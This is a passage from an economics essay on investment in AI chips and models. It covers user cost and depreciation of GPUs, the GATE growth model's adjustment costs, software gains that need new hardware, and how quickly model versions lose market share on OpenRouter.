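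The second-hand prices in *DumpsterCluster* fit the calculation for the A100 but not for the V100. After nearly six years, the A100 was worth 16 percent of its launch price, whereas a six-year schedule would have left it at about 3 percent. After nearly eight years, the V100 was worth less than 1 percent, far below the 12 percent that hardware progress alone would imply. The fitted curves show both chips losing value faster as they age. This favours longer schedules, since prices hold up better in the early years, but the A100's price comes from a time when rents were rising sharply.

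Long contracts can protect an owner from this uncertainty for a while by passing the risk of falling rents to the customer, as long as the customer can still pay. CoreWeave's chief executive says the company's multi-year contracts run longer than the period over which it depreciates the chips.

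## How much to invest, and when

Before buying hardware, the owner needs to know what a year of computing capacity costs and whether the same capacity would be cheaper to buy later. A depreciation schedule is not enough for this decision, because it spreads out a cost that the owner has already paid.

### The yearly cost of a chip

When hardware efficiency is H, a unit of computing capacity costs 1/H dollars. Holding that unit costs its owner interest at the rate r on the money spent, the share δ that fails or retires, and the fall in price as better chips appear. If hardware efficiency grows at the rate g_H, the price of a given capacity falls at the same rate. Adding the three gives the user cost:

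user cost = (r + δ + g_H) / H

If the interest rate r and the failure rate δ are both 10 percent a year and chips never improve, a $30,000 chip costs $6,000 a year to hold, or 20 percent of its price. If buyers instead expect hardware efficiency to grow by 30 percent a year, the yearly cost rises to $15,000, or 50 percent of the price. In the first month, the owner then loses about $250 to interest, $250 to failures and $750 to the falling price of new chips.

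Only expected progress belongs in the formula. A surprise improvement hurts owners just as much, but it comes too late to affect their decision to buy. The last term can also be negative. If buyers expect a shortage to push chip prices up by 5 percent a year, the user cost falls to 15 percent of the price, and buying early looks attractive.

Economists have used this formula for decades. *Explaining the Investment Boom of the 1990s* (Tevlin and Whelan, 2000) applies a version with the same three terms, plus taxes, to American firms' purchases of computers. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) sets the user cost at a required return of 15 percent plus depreciation of 25 percent. It has no separate price term, but its depreciation rate can cover obsolescence as well as failure, because the paper measures capital in dollars and bases the rate on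 a four-year useful life. With failures at 4 to 10 percent a year, 15 to 21 percentage points remain for falling prices, somewhat less than H's initial growth rate of 27.5 percent in *GATE*.

Expected software progress adds no such term. The price of a unit of effective compute, 1/(H × S), falls at the rate g_H + g_S, which looks like an even larger loss for the owner. But the algorithms that make new effective compute cheaper also increase the amount the owner already has, at the rate g_S. The two effects cancel, and the yearly cost of a unit of effective compute is

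(r + δ + g_H) / (H × S)

If better algorithms ran only on new chips, nothing would offset the fall in price, and g_S would be added to the other terms in the brackets. With software improving at 70 percent a year, the user cost in the example would rise from 50 to 120 percent of the purchase price, so a chip would be worth buying now only if it earned at a yearly rate above that price.

### Waiting for a better chip

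A buyer who delays buying a chip avoids its user cost during the delay but also gives up its earnings. So it pays to buy once the chip's yearly earnings exceed its user cost. This is a stricter test than whether the chip will ever pay for itself.

Suppose the $30,000 chip would earn $12,000 a year for as long as it works. Its user cost is $15,000 a year, so the buyer would do better to wait, even though the chip's lifetime earnings are worth $60,000 today with interest and failures at 10 percent each. After about nine months, the price of the same capacity will have fallen to $24,000 and its user cost to $12,000 a year, and waiting any longer would lose money.

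The prospect of better software can also delay a purchase, but for a different reason. If an AI product doesn't work well enough to sell yet, chips bought for it earn little this year, so the buyer waits. Once the product brings in revenue, the buyer gains nothing by waiting for better software.

High revenue is the simplest reason not to wait. At $2.35 an hour, the rate for one-year H100 contracts in March 2026, a chip in constant use brings in about $20,600 a year. That exceeds the $15,000 in the example, although the owner must also pay for electricity, networking and a building. If many buyers wait, capacity grows more slowly than demand, and rents rise until someone finds it worthwhile to buy. The incentive to wait therefore keeps the stock smaller and rents higher, but it doesn't stop purchases altogether.

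Scarce supply can be a reason to buy now or a reason to wait. *GATE* cites a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. When suppliers have more orders than they can fill, a buyer who gives up a place in the queue to save nine months may lose far more time than that. But if buyers expect the shortage to end soon, they have a good reason to wait, because prices should fall when it does.

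Rivalry can make firms buy hardware even when the rent wouldn't justify it. Wachter and Wachter point to a 1980 result by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz about research races in which the winner takes most of the market. Each firm invests as if it might win, so together they invest more than is best for the group. Golub raises the same possibility in his review of GATE. A company in such a race worries more about what a competitor might train on this year's chips than about the price of next year's chips.

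Large technology companies have increased their investment rather than wait. Wachter and Wachter add up capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, including some unrelated to AI. The total rose from $226 billion in 2024 to $381 billion in 2025, with $755 billion forecast for 2026 and their own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. According to *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, the third quarter of 2025 was the first in which the largest American technology firms spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations. These figures can't show whether the firms were seeking high rents, worried about shortages or competing with each other.

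### How large a stock

In the long run, buyers add chips until the rent on a unit of capacity equals its user cost. Write u for r + δ + g_H. The price of effective compute then settles at u/(H × S). With the demand curve that gave the short-run rent formula, where A is the size of the market and ε the elasticity of demand, users then want

C = A × (H × S / u)^ε

Dividing by H × S gives V, the value of the stock at today's prices:

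V = A × u^(−ε) × (H × S)^(ε−1)

H and S appear only as a product, so a given proportional rise in either has the same effect on how much effective compute people want and how many dollars' worth of chips they want to own. The table shows the long-run effect of doubling one of them, with u and A unchanged.

| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Effective compute | Dollar value of the stock | Raw capacity, if H doubled | Raw capacity, if S doubled |
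|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | × 2 | × 1 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 | × 4 | × 2 |

The last two columns show how the transitions differ. At ε = 1, a doubling of S leaves owners with the raw capacity they want, so effective compute reaches its new level at once. After a doubling of H, they have to double their raw capacity by buying chips. At ε = 0.5, a doubling of S leaves them with too many chips. If they stopped buying and lost 10 percent of their capacity a year, the surplus would last about three and a half years.

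The asymmetry also remains in u, which contains g_H but not g_S. Suppose ε is 1, so users' total spending on chip time stays at $100 billion a year. The table compares stocks at the same levels of H and S, with r and δ at 10 percent. Purchases are the amount that keeps the dollar value of the stock constant.

| | User cost (share of price) | Value of the stock | Yearly purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
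| No expected progress | 20% | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| H grows at 30%, S at any rate | 50% | $200 billion | $80 billion |
| H grows at 30%, S at 70%, but algorithms improve only new chips | 120% | $83 billion | $92 billion |

Expected hardware progress makes the stock of chips smaller but yearly purchases larger, because owners have to keep making up for obsolescence. Chip sales can therefore boom even when buyers have a strong incentive to wait. The last row shows that if algorithms improved only new chips, as hardware progress does, users in this example would have 58 percent less effective compute for the same money, although chip makers would sell more.

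How the stock responds to progress depends heavily on ε, and data on business computers from the late twentieth century provide some evidence of its size. Tevlin and Whelan estimate that between 1980 and 1997 a 1 percent fall in the user cost of computers raised the long-run stock by about 1.6 percent, compared with only 0.18 percent for all equipment together. A 1 percent fall in the purchase price of computers raised the stock by 1.83 percent, a stronger response than to interest rates and taxes. Their explanation is that firms adjust most to changes they expect to last, and that a technical advance that makes computers cheaper is unlikely to reverse.

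If ε were 1.83 for AI chips, doubling either H or S would raise the desired value of the stock by 78 percent. Whether that value applies is very uncertain, partly because AI chips do different work. Software also improved during those years, and Tevlin and Whelan have no separate measure of technological changes that made computers more useful, so some of the response they attribute to falling prices may be due to software.

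Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, from spending to the progress that would justify it. They divide the five firms' $155 billion of investment in 2022 by a 25 percent depreciation rate, which gives a starting stock of $620 billion. They then calculate that the desired stock must have risen by a factor of about 2.7 to make $2,452 billion of investment between 2024 and 2027 worthwhile. They interpret this rise as a jump in the AI sector's productivity.

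In the long-run formula, a 2.7-fold rise in V could come from a larger market, better chips, better algorithms or a lower user cost. At ε = 2, one year of progress at GATE's starting rates would be almost enough to produce that rise by itself. At ε = 1, progress in H and S would contribute nothing, and the market would have to be 2.7 times as large. Investment data alone can't distinguish between these explanations, or rule out that the firms were too optimistic, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge.

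### The cost of expanding quickly

The long-run formula says nothing about how fast the stock gets there. In *GATE*, buyers who expand quickly pay more than the normal price of the chips, because factories, specialised materials and data centres take time to add. If x is the capacity they buy in a year as a share of the existing stock, their total spending is

V × ((1 + a_Q × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a_Q)

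The exponent χ sets how steeply costs rise. The timescale a_Q, in years, sets how slow expansion must be to avoid that rise. When x is tiny, spending is close to V × x, the ordinary price.

When χ = 2 (the quadratic case) and a_Q = 1, spending simplifies to V × (x + x²/2). If the stock would cost $100 billion to buy today and the budget is $50 billion, then x + x²/2 = 0.5, so x is about 41 percent. About $41 billion of the budget pays for chips, and about $9 billion covers the extra cost of investing quickly.

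Now let H double. The old stock would cost only $50 billion to buy, so the same budget equals its whole value. Setting x + x²/2 equal to 1 gives x = 73 percent. Without the extra cost of faster expansion, twice the efficiency would have bought twice the growth, or 83 percent. (GATE's documentation says that spending this much at these settings loses around 70 percent of the money. By its own equation, 73 percent buys chips and 27 percent is lost.)

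Doubling S has no such cost. The table assumes 100 units of effective compute at the start and the same budget in each case, and it excludes failures. The default settings, χ = 4 and a_Q = 2, are much harsher than the quadratic case.

| | No progress | H doubles | S doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic case: growth in raw capacity | 41% | 73% | 41% |
| Quadratic case: effective compute afterwards | 141 | 173 | 283 |
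| Default settings: growth in raw capacity | 25% | 37% | 25% |
| Default settings: effective compute afterwards | 125 | 137 | 250 |

GATE's default adjustment costs look too high for recent years. With those costs, tripling the stock of chips within a year would cost about twelve times the chips' normal price, even if none of the old ones failed. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Buyers installed 2.7 times as much capacity that year as in 2024, while the five large firms' capital spending rose by only 69 percent. The capacity and spending figures cover different buyers and kinds of spending, but costs as steep as GATE's should have made spending rise faster than capacity. Golub, who reviewed the model before these figures existed, had already called some of its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial.

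#### Operations or chips?

GATE bases the penalty on growth in operations, a choice that is also open to question. If a new design doubles the speed of each chip and factories make as many chips as before, x doubles and the penalty rises, even though no factory has expanded.

*GATE* justifies its penalty by citing bottlenecks such as lithography machines and new factories, which limit how many chips the industry can make. A penalty on the number of chips made would fit these bottlenecks better. Under that penalty, the budget in the quadratic example would still buy 41 new chips for every 100 installed. Each new chip would be twice as fast, so raw capacity would grow by the full 83 percent.

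Whether we count operations or chips also matters when progress is steady. Suppose spending grows at 30 percent a year, owners lose 10 percent of their chips each year and H grows at 27.5 percent a year. New chips then make up 67.5 percent of the stock each year if we count operations, but 40 percent if we count chips. At the default settings, buyers would pay 5.5 times the normal price if we count operations and 3 times if we count chips.

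GATE's form of adjustment cost has a precedent in Kiley's *Computers and Growth with Costs of Adjustment* (1999), which also makes the cost depend on growth in quality-adjusted computing and lets it shrink in dollars as computers get cheaper. Kiley notes that his model needs this scaling to have a balanced growth path. But a penalty based on the number of chips rather than operations would also meet this requirement if the price per chip is constant, because it would stay a constant share of spending when spending grows steadily.

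Kiley considers a different kind of cost, which includes reorganising workplaces and interrupting normal work while firms install new machines. He calculates that these costs lowered measured US productivity growth by about half a percentage point a year after 1974. They might well depend on how much computing power a firm has to absorb rather than on how many machines it installs. If so, a sudden doubling of S should also be costly, since it gives the firm as much extra computing power to find a use for as an equivalent hardware upgrade would.

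A bottleneck in manufacturing suggests a penalty on chips, while a bottleneck in putting computing to use suggests a penalty on effective compute. GATE's penalty is on raw operations, which fall between the two, and is hard to justify by either bottleneck. Hardware progress would spread faster than in GATE if the penalty were on chips, and software progress would lose part of its advantage if the penalty were on effective compute.

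### Quick adjustment and uneven spending

Rice (2026), in *The macroeconomics of AI capacity*, studies an economy with both AI capacity and conventional capital. After a disturbance, AI capacity closes half the gap to its long-run level in about seven quarters, whereas conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust. Rice attributes the difference to how quickly AI hardware becomes obsolete, which forces owners to spend heavily on replacement.

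Rice's figure of seven quarters is close to what the user-cost example implies. If spending is constant, a gap in the dollar value of the stock closes at δ + g_H, the rate at which old chips lose value. With δ at 10 percent and g_H at 30 percent, half the gap closes in 1.7 years, or about seven quarters.

Rice also finds that short-lived hardware makes investment volatile. Modest changes in gross spending (all purchases, including replacements) can produce large swings in measured AI investment while the stock hardly moves. Net investment, which is purchases minus depreciation, provides the simplest example. Suppose a $100 billion stock loses $40 billion of value a year. If purchases rise 11 percent, from $45 billion to $50 billion, net investment doubles from $5 billion to $10 billion.

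Gross spending on chips swings widely mainly when the amount of computing that firms want changes a lot and they try to adjust quickly. A short life doesn't by itself make spending volatile. Owners of $100 billion of chips that depreciate by 40 percent a year have to raise their purchases from $40 billion to $45 billion to expand the stock by 5 percent in a year. For the same expansion, owners of $100 billion of buildings that depreciate by 5 percent a year would have to double their purchases, from $5 billion to $10 billion.

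In an example that Wachter and Wachter calculate without adjustment costs, firms invest $1,715 billion in 2028 because they see an even chance of another jump in productivity the next year. Investment in 2029 rises to $5,758 billion if the jump comes and falls to $741 billion if it doesn't. Adjustment costs would smooth this path, but with the standard quadratic kind, investment starts high after a single jump in productivity and then slows down. Actual spending by the five firms grew faster each year from 2024 to the forecast for 2026. One plausible reason is that the firms were responding to a series of improvements in chips, algorithms and demand, each of which raised the capital stock they wanted.

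How long hardware lasts matters beyond the industry. In Rice's model, lowering depreciation by two percentage points a quarter raises welfare by as much as a 0.36 percent increase in consumption would. A compute tax of the same size shrinks the long-run stock of AI capacity by around a fifth. Both work through the user cost, as does a change in expected hardware progress.

### Twenty-five trillion dollars

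The planner in GATE invests far more than any real economy does. Epoch AI reports that the model's optimal investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. Even the $1.09 trillion that the five large firms may spend in 2027 would be only about 1 percent of world output.

The planner moves resources out of ordinary capital and into computing long before the computing produces much, mainly because automating all work even slightly sooner is worth a great deal. The world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year, and in the model AI can eventually do all their work.

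The planner does this despite a very high user cost. GATE has no market interest rate, but its assumptions about how households value consumption imply an equivalent rate of 5 percent plus 1.45 times the growth rate of consumption. This rate is about 9 percent if consumption grows at 3 percent a year. It rises to 34 percent if consumption grows at 20 percent, because people who will soon be much richer are reluctant to give up consumption now. Adding GATE's 30 percent for physical depreciation and 27.5 percent for hardware progress to that 34 percent brings the user cost to about 92 percent of a chip's price, before any adjustment costs.

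If algorithms improved only new chips, that would add another 70 points and give the planner much more reason to delay. In GATE, the asymmetry therefore favors early investment. But the $50 trillion prize would be just as large without the asymmetry.

*GATE*'s announcement called an immediate jump to such spending unrealistic. Epoch AI tested two possible explanations for the gap between modeled and actual investment. Assuming that firms capture only part of the benefit of their research barely changed initial investment. Adding uncertainty about how far automation can go lowered it from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still more than $16 trillion a year.

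In the second test, the planner starts out believing there is an even chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. As computing grows, the planner sees what AI can do and rules out possibilities that prove false. However, *GATE* requires the true path to end in full automation, so the planner's doubts always turn out to be wrong. The test can therefore show how much caution slows investment, but not what happens if people spend trillions of dollars on chips and automation then stalls.

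Firms in a market may invest less than a single planner would because competitors benefit from their research, or more because they are racing for the same customers. Golub adds that the people who control AI research don't bear the risks it creates for others, so slower development might be better for society. He recommends adding taxes and subsidies to the model to see how such distortions change its path. The planner can also redirect a quarter of the world's output at will, while a company that spends more than it earns has to draw on savings or find outside funding.

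Epoch AI suggests further reasons for the gap, including fear of future regulation or heavy taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and investors' tendency to assume that the future will resemble the past. It also accepts that investors may see something the model gets wrong. It concludes that the result should move people at least somewhat towards thinking that current investment is too low, once they have weighed the harms AI might cause. This claim is modest given the $25 trillion figure, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger one.

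## Where the division breaks down

The calculations so far assume that a better algorithm improves every chip already in use. This is too simple in two ways. Some software gains need features that only newer chips have, so they spread only as fast as owners buy those chips. AI companies' capital also includes expensive trained models, and a better training algorithm does not improve a model that a developer has already trained.

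### Software that needs new chips

The division between hardware and software breaks down most clearly with number formats. A chip stores each of a model's parameters in a fixed number of bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. Formats with fewer bits are less precise, but they take up less memory, and a chip with circuits designed for them can do more operations per second. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would take up about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 336 gigabytes at four.

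Getting a model to work well with 4-bit numbers is a software advance, because researchers have to stop rounding errors from spoiling its answers. But the full benefit requires new hardware. Nvidia lists 4-bit arithmetic among the features of its Blackwell chips. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, has no circuits for it. A Hopper chip can store parameters in four bits, but it has to convert them to a larger format before calculating, so it saves memory without doing arithmetic any faster.

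It is unclear whether a growth model should count the move to numbers with fewer bits as hardware or software progress. *GATE* starts from the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers and bases its hardware ceiling on 4-bit numbers. It therefore counts the whole move as hardware progress, although the faster circuits would be of little use without new algorithms that can work with fewer bits.

Memory size can also decide whether a method works. SemiAnalysis compared two of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200 with 192 gigabytes of memory and the GB300 with 288, on the same DeepSeek model. The GB300's extra memory allowed a way of dividing the work that didn't fit on the GB200. At moderate response speeds, the GB300 did 2.31 times as much work per dollar even though it cost 20 percent more to own and run, so each chip did nearly 2.8 times as much work.

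Another method, wide expert parallelism, depends on fast links between chips. Many recent models contain a large number of sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token (a word or piece of a word). When users want fast answers, the chips spend much of their time loading the experts' parameters from memory. Wide expert parallelism spreads the experts over more chips so that each chip has fewer to load, but the chips then have to exchange results at every layer.

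An ordinary server has fast links between eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, while the company's NVL72 rack has fast links between 72 chips of the same generation. SemiAnalysis could spread the experts of DeepSeek-R1 over as many as 32 chips in the rack but only eight in an ordinary server, where traffic to any more chips would have to use a slower network.

*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), SemiAnalysis's continuously updated test of how fast chips run AI models, measured how much the links increase output. When each user received 60 tokens a second, a chip in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an ordinary server. At 130 tokens a second the advantage almost disappeared, because the chips then handle few requests at once and eight chips are enough. An owner of ordinary servers can install the same software at no cost but would still miss most of the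 gain measured at 60 tokens a second.

### The same chip a few months later

Other software gains clearly reach installed chips. MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks, includes tests of how fast a system can run a given model. Nvidia compared results for the GB300 from two rounds about six months apart, the second in April 2026. The same hardware produced 1.2 to 2.8 times as many tokens in the second round. Nvidia attributes the gains on DeepSeek-R1 partly to faster versions of the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations and to a better division of requests between chips.

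InferenceX, which is not run by a chip maker, provides similar comparisons, though chip makers supply equipment for it and help check the settings for their own chips. For training, Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* reports that, by Nvidia's figures, the GB300's speed rose from 1,088 to 1,648 trillion operations per second per chip.

| Chip | Test | Period | Output compared with the start | Reported by |
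|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | DeepSeek-R1, with limits on response time | Six months to April 2026 | × 2.77 | Nvidia |
| GB300 | DeepSeek-R1, no time limits | Six months to April 2026 | × 1.68 | Nvidia |
| GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B, with limits on response time | Six months to April 2026 | × 1.52 | Nvidia |
| GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B, no time limits | Six months to April 2026 | × 1.21 | Nvidia |
| GB300 | Training | November 2025 to June 2026 | × 1.51 | Digital Citizen |
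| B200 | DeepSeek-R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Up to × 2 | Patel and colleagues |
| AMD MI355X | DeepSeek-R1 | Under two months | Almost × 2 | Patel and colleagues |
| H200 | DeepSeek-R1 | Four months from October 2025 | No change | Patel and colleagues |

At GATE's starting rate, software efficiency would rise 1.42-fold in six months, and three of the four MLPerf gains are larger than that. They are also comparable to the gain from a new generation of chips. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the September round, reports that Nvidia made further software gains of up to 1.6-fold since April and that its new Vera Rubin chips were 95 percent faster than the GB300. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* also compares Nvidia's largest software gain with AMD's 3.1-fold gain from a new chip, but warns that the two measure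 fundamentally different things.

Nvidia uses its software gains as a selling point. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), the company promises that software will keep making Vera Rubin systems more valuable after customers buy them. The GB300's record supports this promise for the first year or so.

The H200 is a reason not to extend it much further. Patel and colleagues explain that its software was excellent from the start and that the chip was already close to its theoretical limit on this task. The fastest gains in the table come from new chips with immature software, where engineers were still learning to use particular machines, much as the workers at the Lawrence No. 2 cotton mill did.

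However, these benchmarks keep the model the same, so they leave out a large part of software progress. An H200 that runs DeepSeek-R1 no faster than before can still do more useful work if its owner switches to a better model of the same size. The H200's flat result therefore shows only that one source of growth in S had run out for that chip.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

GATE's single value of S can't represent algorithms that help more at some scales than at others, a limitation that Epoch AI acknowledges.

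InferenceX has measured this for inference. Wide expert parallelism, for instance, helped much only when the chips served many users together. On AMD's MI355X, using separate groups of chips to read the prompt and write the answer beat the ordinary arrangement only with large batches of requests, although Patel and colleagues think poorly optimised software was probably the reason.

*GATE*'s argument about training is more theoretical. It cites 2024 work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. An algorithm that reduced this traffic would do little for a small run but could make a very large one practical.

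Suppose an algorithm's benefit grows with the size of the training run, so that S rises with the 0.1 power of physical compute. A run ten times as large then gains 26 percent more from the algorithm, and a run 10,000 times as large gains 2.5 times as much. Doubling a run's physical compute would multiply its effective compute by 2.14 instead of 2, because the algorithm is also more efficient in the larger run.

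In that case, buying chips raises S as well as Q. A developer that bought none would get only the part of the improvement available at its present scale. But it could also increase its scale without new chips, by putting more of its existing chips into one run or letting the run last longer.

### A model with partly embodied software

A modeller can represent software that needs new chips by letting only part of software progress reach the existing stock. Let b be the share of growth in S that works only on newly installed chips. New chips still run the latest software, while the software on old ones improves at (1 − b) × g_S. GATE's law of motion becomes

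dC/dt = (1 − b) × C × (dS/dt)/S − δ × C + I × H × S

With b = 0 this is the original equation, and with b = 1 the software term disappears, as in the version where algorithms improve only new chips. If spending, H and S all grow steadily, effective compute settles at

C = I × H × S / (g + g_H + δ + b × g_S)

The next table uses GATE's starting growth rates for H and S, with physical depreciation of 10 percent a year. The two middle columns show effective compute relative to a value of 100 for the case where all software progress reaches every chip.

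| Share tied to new chips (b) | Effective compute, constant spending | Effective compute, spending growing at 0.9 | Growth of effective compute if nobody buys chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 60% a year |
| 0.25 | 68 | 88 | 42.5% a year |
| 0.5 | 52 | 78 | 25% a year |
| 1 | 35 | 65 | −10% a year |

With constant spending, tying a quarter of software progress to new chips lowers effective compute by almost a third. The loss is large because software improves much faster than chips are replaced. When spending grows quickly, most chips are new, so the loss is only 12 percent.

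Partial embodiment gives buyers another reason to wait. The user cost rises by b × g_S, because an owner's chips no longer get the full benefit of future software. For the $30,000 chip with a user cost of 50 percent of its price, a b of 0.25 would raise that cost to 67.5 percent of the price.

The benchmarks don't determine the value of b. The contrast between the B200 and the H200 suggests that b is high for the software that runs a given model, but better models can run on both chips, which suggests that b is low for other software advances.

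The equation also wrongly assumes that installed chips improve at a constant rate for as long as they work. In the benchmarks, gains came quickly on new chips and had stopped on the older H200. A more realistic version would slow software growth as each chip ages. It would behave much like GATE during a boom, when most chips are young. In a long slump, the whole stock would age, and installed chips would gain less and less from new software.

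Prices are unlikely to separate the two kinds of progress either. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, point out that computers and software used to be distinct products with their own prices, while a deployed AI model combines the contributions of both. They propose measuring the price of AI as the cost of a unit of useful output, whichever part of the system lowered it. This suits their aim of tracking how quickly AI spreads through the economy, but the index would fall by the same amount whether an improvement reached all chips or only new ones.

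### Trained models as capital

Besides the stock of effective compute, GATE keeps track of the largest training run, C_T, measured in total effective operations. It grows according to

dC_T/dt = D

D is the effective compute the planner assigns to training each year. The rule for C_T has no software term, unlike the law of motion for effective compute, so an improvement in S raises C_T only through later training.

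Suppose a developer has put 100 units of effective compute into a model when a researcher doubles S. All the developer's chips can now do twice as much, but the model is still a 100-unit model. Raising it to 200 takes another 100 units of training, which now requires half as many physical operations as the first 100 did. Progress in training algorithms is therefore embodied in trained models, and models trained at different times form vintages, as machines do.

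| Improvement | Effect on chips already installed | Effect on models already trained |
|---|---|---|
| Better chip design | None | Cheaper to run, on new chips only |
| Better software for running models | More output, mainly on recent chips | Cheaper to run |
| Better training algorithm | More useful training per operation | None without further training |

The last column has exceptions. Developers can update a finished model with new data or let it work longer on each answer, and GATE's documentation notes that this makes the distinction between training and inference less clear. The MLPerf gains are an example of the middle row, since engineers made DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B faster after both models were finished.

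GATE treats training as continuous additions to the same run, whereas developers also train new models from scratch. Epoch AI defends this simplification by arguing that budgets grow so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total. If spending grows at 0.9 and H and S grow at their starting rates, 85 percent of the effective compute in the largest run comes from the past year. With constant spending, the share is still 62 percent.

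The rule has no depreciation term because a model's parameters do not wear out. A planner who cares only about what models can do doesn't need one. But a company that sells access to a model has to consider what customers will pay for it, which can fall even if the model doesn't change.

### How quickly a model version loses its customers

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, published in December 2026 by Yukun Zhang, Tianyang Zhang and Qiqi Xu, measures this loss. The data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers pay to use models from nearly every major AI company. The authors reconstructed weekly sales of 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026, mostly from archived copies of the marketplace's web pages. Each version is one fixed set of parameters, so any loss of value is obsolescence.

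Each version's share of the marketplace's revenue was measured from its fourth week on sale, after customers had had time to adopt it. For frontier versions (those in the top tenth for capability at launch), the median share was down by half within 12 weeks, by three quarters after 20 weeks and by 96 percent after a year.

How quickly a frontier version loses share varies widely with what customers use it for. Its share halved in nine weeks in programming and in about seven months in role-play, and it did not decline in translation. Because programming accounts for half of the classified use, the overall rate mainly reflects programming.

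#### Who takes the lost share

Rival models at least roughly as capable as a leading version appeared more than once every two weeks, so the authors could not compare periods with and without competition. They instead used a baseline of versions that had been on sale for at least 26 weeks at an unchanged price, since the appeal of these versions should stay about the same from week to week. If their combined share fell, the alternatives must have improved, and the authors could credit the improvement to the versions that gained share.

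By this method, newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year. The same company's newer versions took between a tenth and a seventh, or about a third if customers tend to stay with one company. Price changes accounted for almost none of the loss, since companies rarely changed a version's price after launch.

The rivals' share of four fifths depends on the choice of fixed point. It ranges from 76 to 90 percent with minimum ages between 12 and 45 weeks, but drops to 53 percent at 52 weeks. It is about two thirds if frontier versions are defined as the best tenth of each week's new arrivals instead of the best tenth on sale. Rivals remain the largest cause in all these cases.

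Zhang, Zhang and Xu also derive the rate of decline from a model of customers' choices:

rate of decline = θ × (1 − s) × g_A

θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability, s is the version's own market share, and g_A is how fast the best available capability improves. Their estimates are 2.74 for θ, 1.6 percent for s and 1.03 for g_A, which give a rate of 2.78 a year with continuous compounding. The accounting method, which uses neither θ nor g_A, gives 2.56. The agreement is good evidence that a version loses share because the alternatives keep improving.

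#### Shares of a growing market

A 96 percent fall in market share corresponds to a smaller fall in revenue, because total revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over the same part of a typical frontier version's first year. With that much growth, a version whose share shrinks to a twelfth still earns as much as before. Among the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median version's revenue had fallen by 8 percent.

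Those 28 versions were still available, and versions that companies withdrew earlier had lost share faster. OpenRouter's revenue also grew faster than that of the largest AI developers. If it had grown only as fast as theirs, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent. That range is probably a better estimate of how much a version's revenue falls outside OpenRouter, though it still relies on OpenRouter's market shares.

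OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one line of text, whereas a large company with a negotiated contract and carefully tested software usually takes longer to switch. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that even on OpenRouter, only 35.8 percent of applications used two or more models in the latest month of its data. But an application can use one model at a time and still replace it often. Zhang, Zhang and Xu followed 277 applications and found that frontier versions lost share within them about as fast as they did across the whole marketplace. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of its arrival on OpenRouter.

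#### What the developer keeps

When a version loses its customers, its developer can still use the data, methods and equipment behind it to build the next one. The estimate of how long this advantage lasts is based on 47 new releases that improved a developer's position relative to the five leading developers. On average, about a third of the gain was gone after six months and three fifths after a year. The estimated rate of loss is 0.5 to 0.7 a year with continuous compounding, or 39 to 50 percent a year, compared with 96 percent for a version. This estimate is much less certain than the one for versions, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.42 for the main measure.

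A developer's spending on models therefore creates one asset that loses nearly all its value in a year and another that keeps half or more. No developer reveals how it divides its spending between the two. If all the spending went into versions, between 76 and 86 percent of each year's total would only replace value lost to obsolescence.

Taken alone, the version has to earn back its value in roughly four months. With a required return of 10 percent, its user cost is about 330 percent of its value a year, compared with 50 percent for the chip in the earlier example. For a version that cost $500 million to develop, the paper's calculation implies that annualised revenue must reach about $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion within about a month of launch, assuming a 60 percent margin and revenue growth like that of the large developers. Developing a version that falls short of this can still be a sensible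 investment, because some of the spending also pays for later versions.

#### Value and capability

Adding a 96 percent depreciation rate to GATE's rule for C_T would be a mistake, because the rule measures what the largest training run has made possible, and a rival's new release does not reduce that. Counting chips by their operations differs from counting them by their price in the same way.

Developers also lose less when they retire a model than when they retire a working chip, because they keep the computing capacity and can use it to run a better model. Across four large developers, the median time from a version's release to its withdrawal was 16 months. Developers usually announced the withdrawal about 11 months after release, when the version had only 2.5 percent of its peak market share left.

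Zhang, Zhang and Xu's estimates imply that the private reward for improving a model is smaller than the benefit to society, even though the rapid loss of value might suggest that companies spend too much on taking customers from each other. A better model takes profit from rivals, but they estimate this loss at about three quarters of what customers gain beyond the price they pay. The estimate covers only developers and their customers, so it leaves out any wider harm from faster AI development, such as the risks that Golub had in mind. It also depends on how sensitive customers are to prices, which the data measure poorly, but the conclusion holds for all the sensitivity estimates they consider most plausible.

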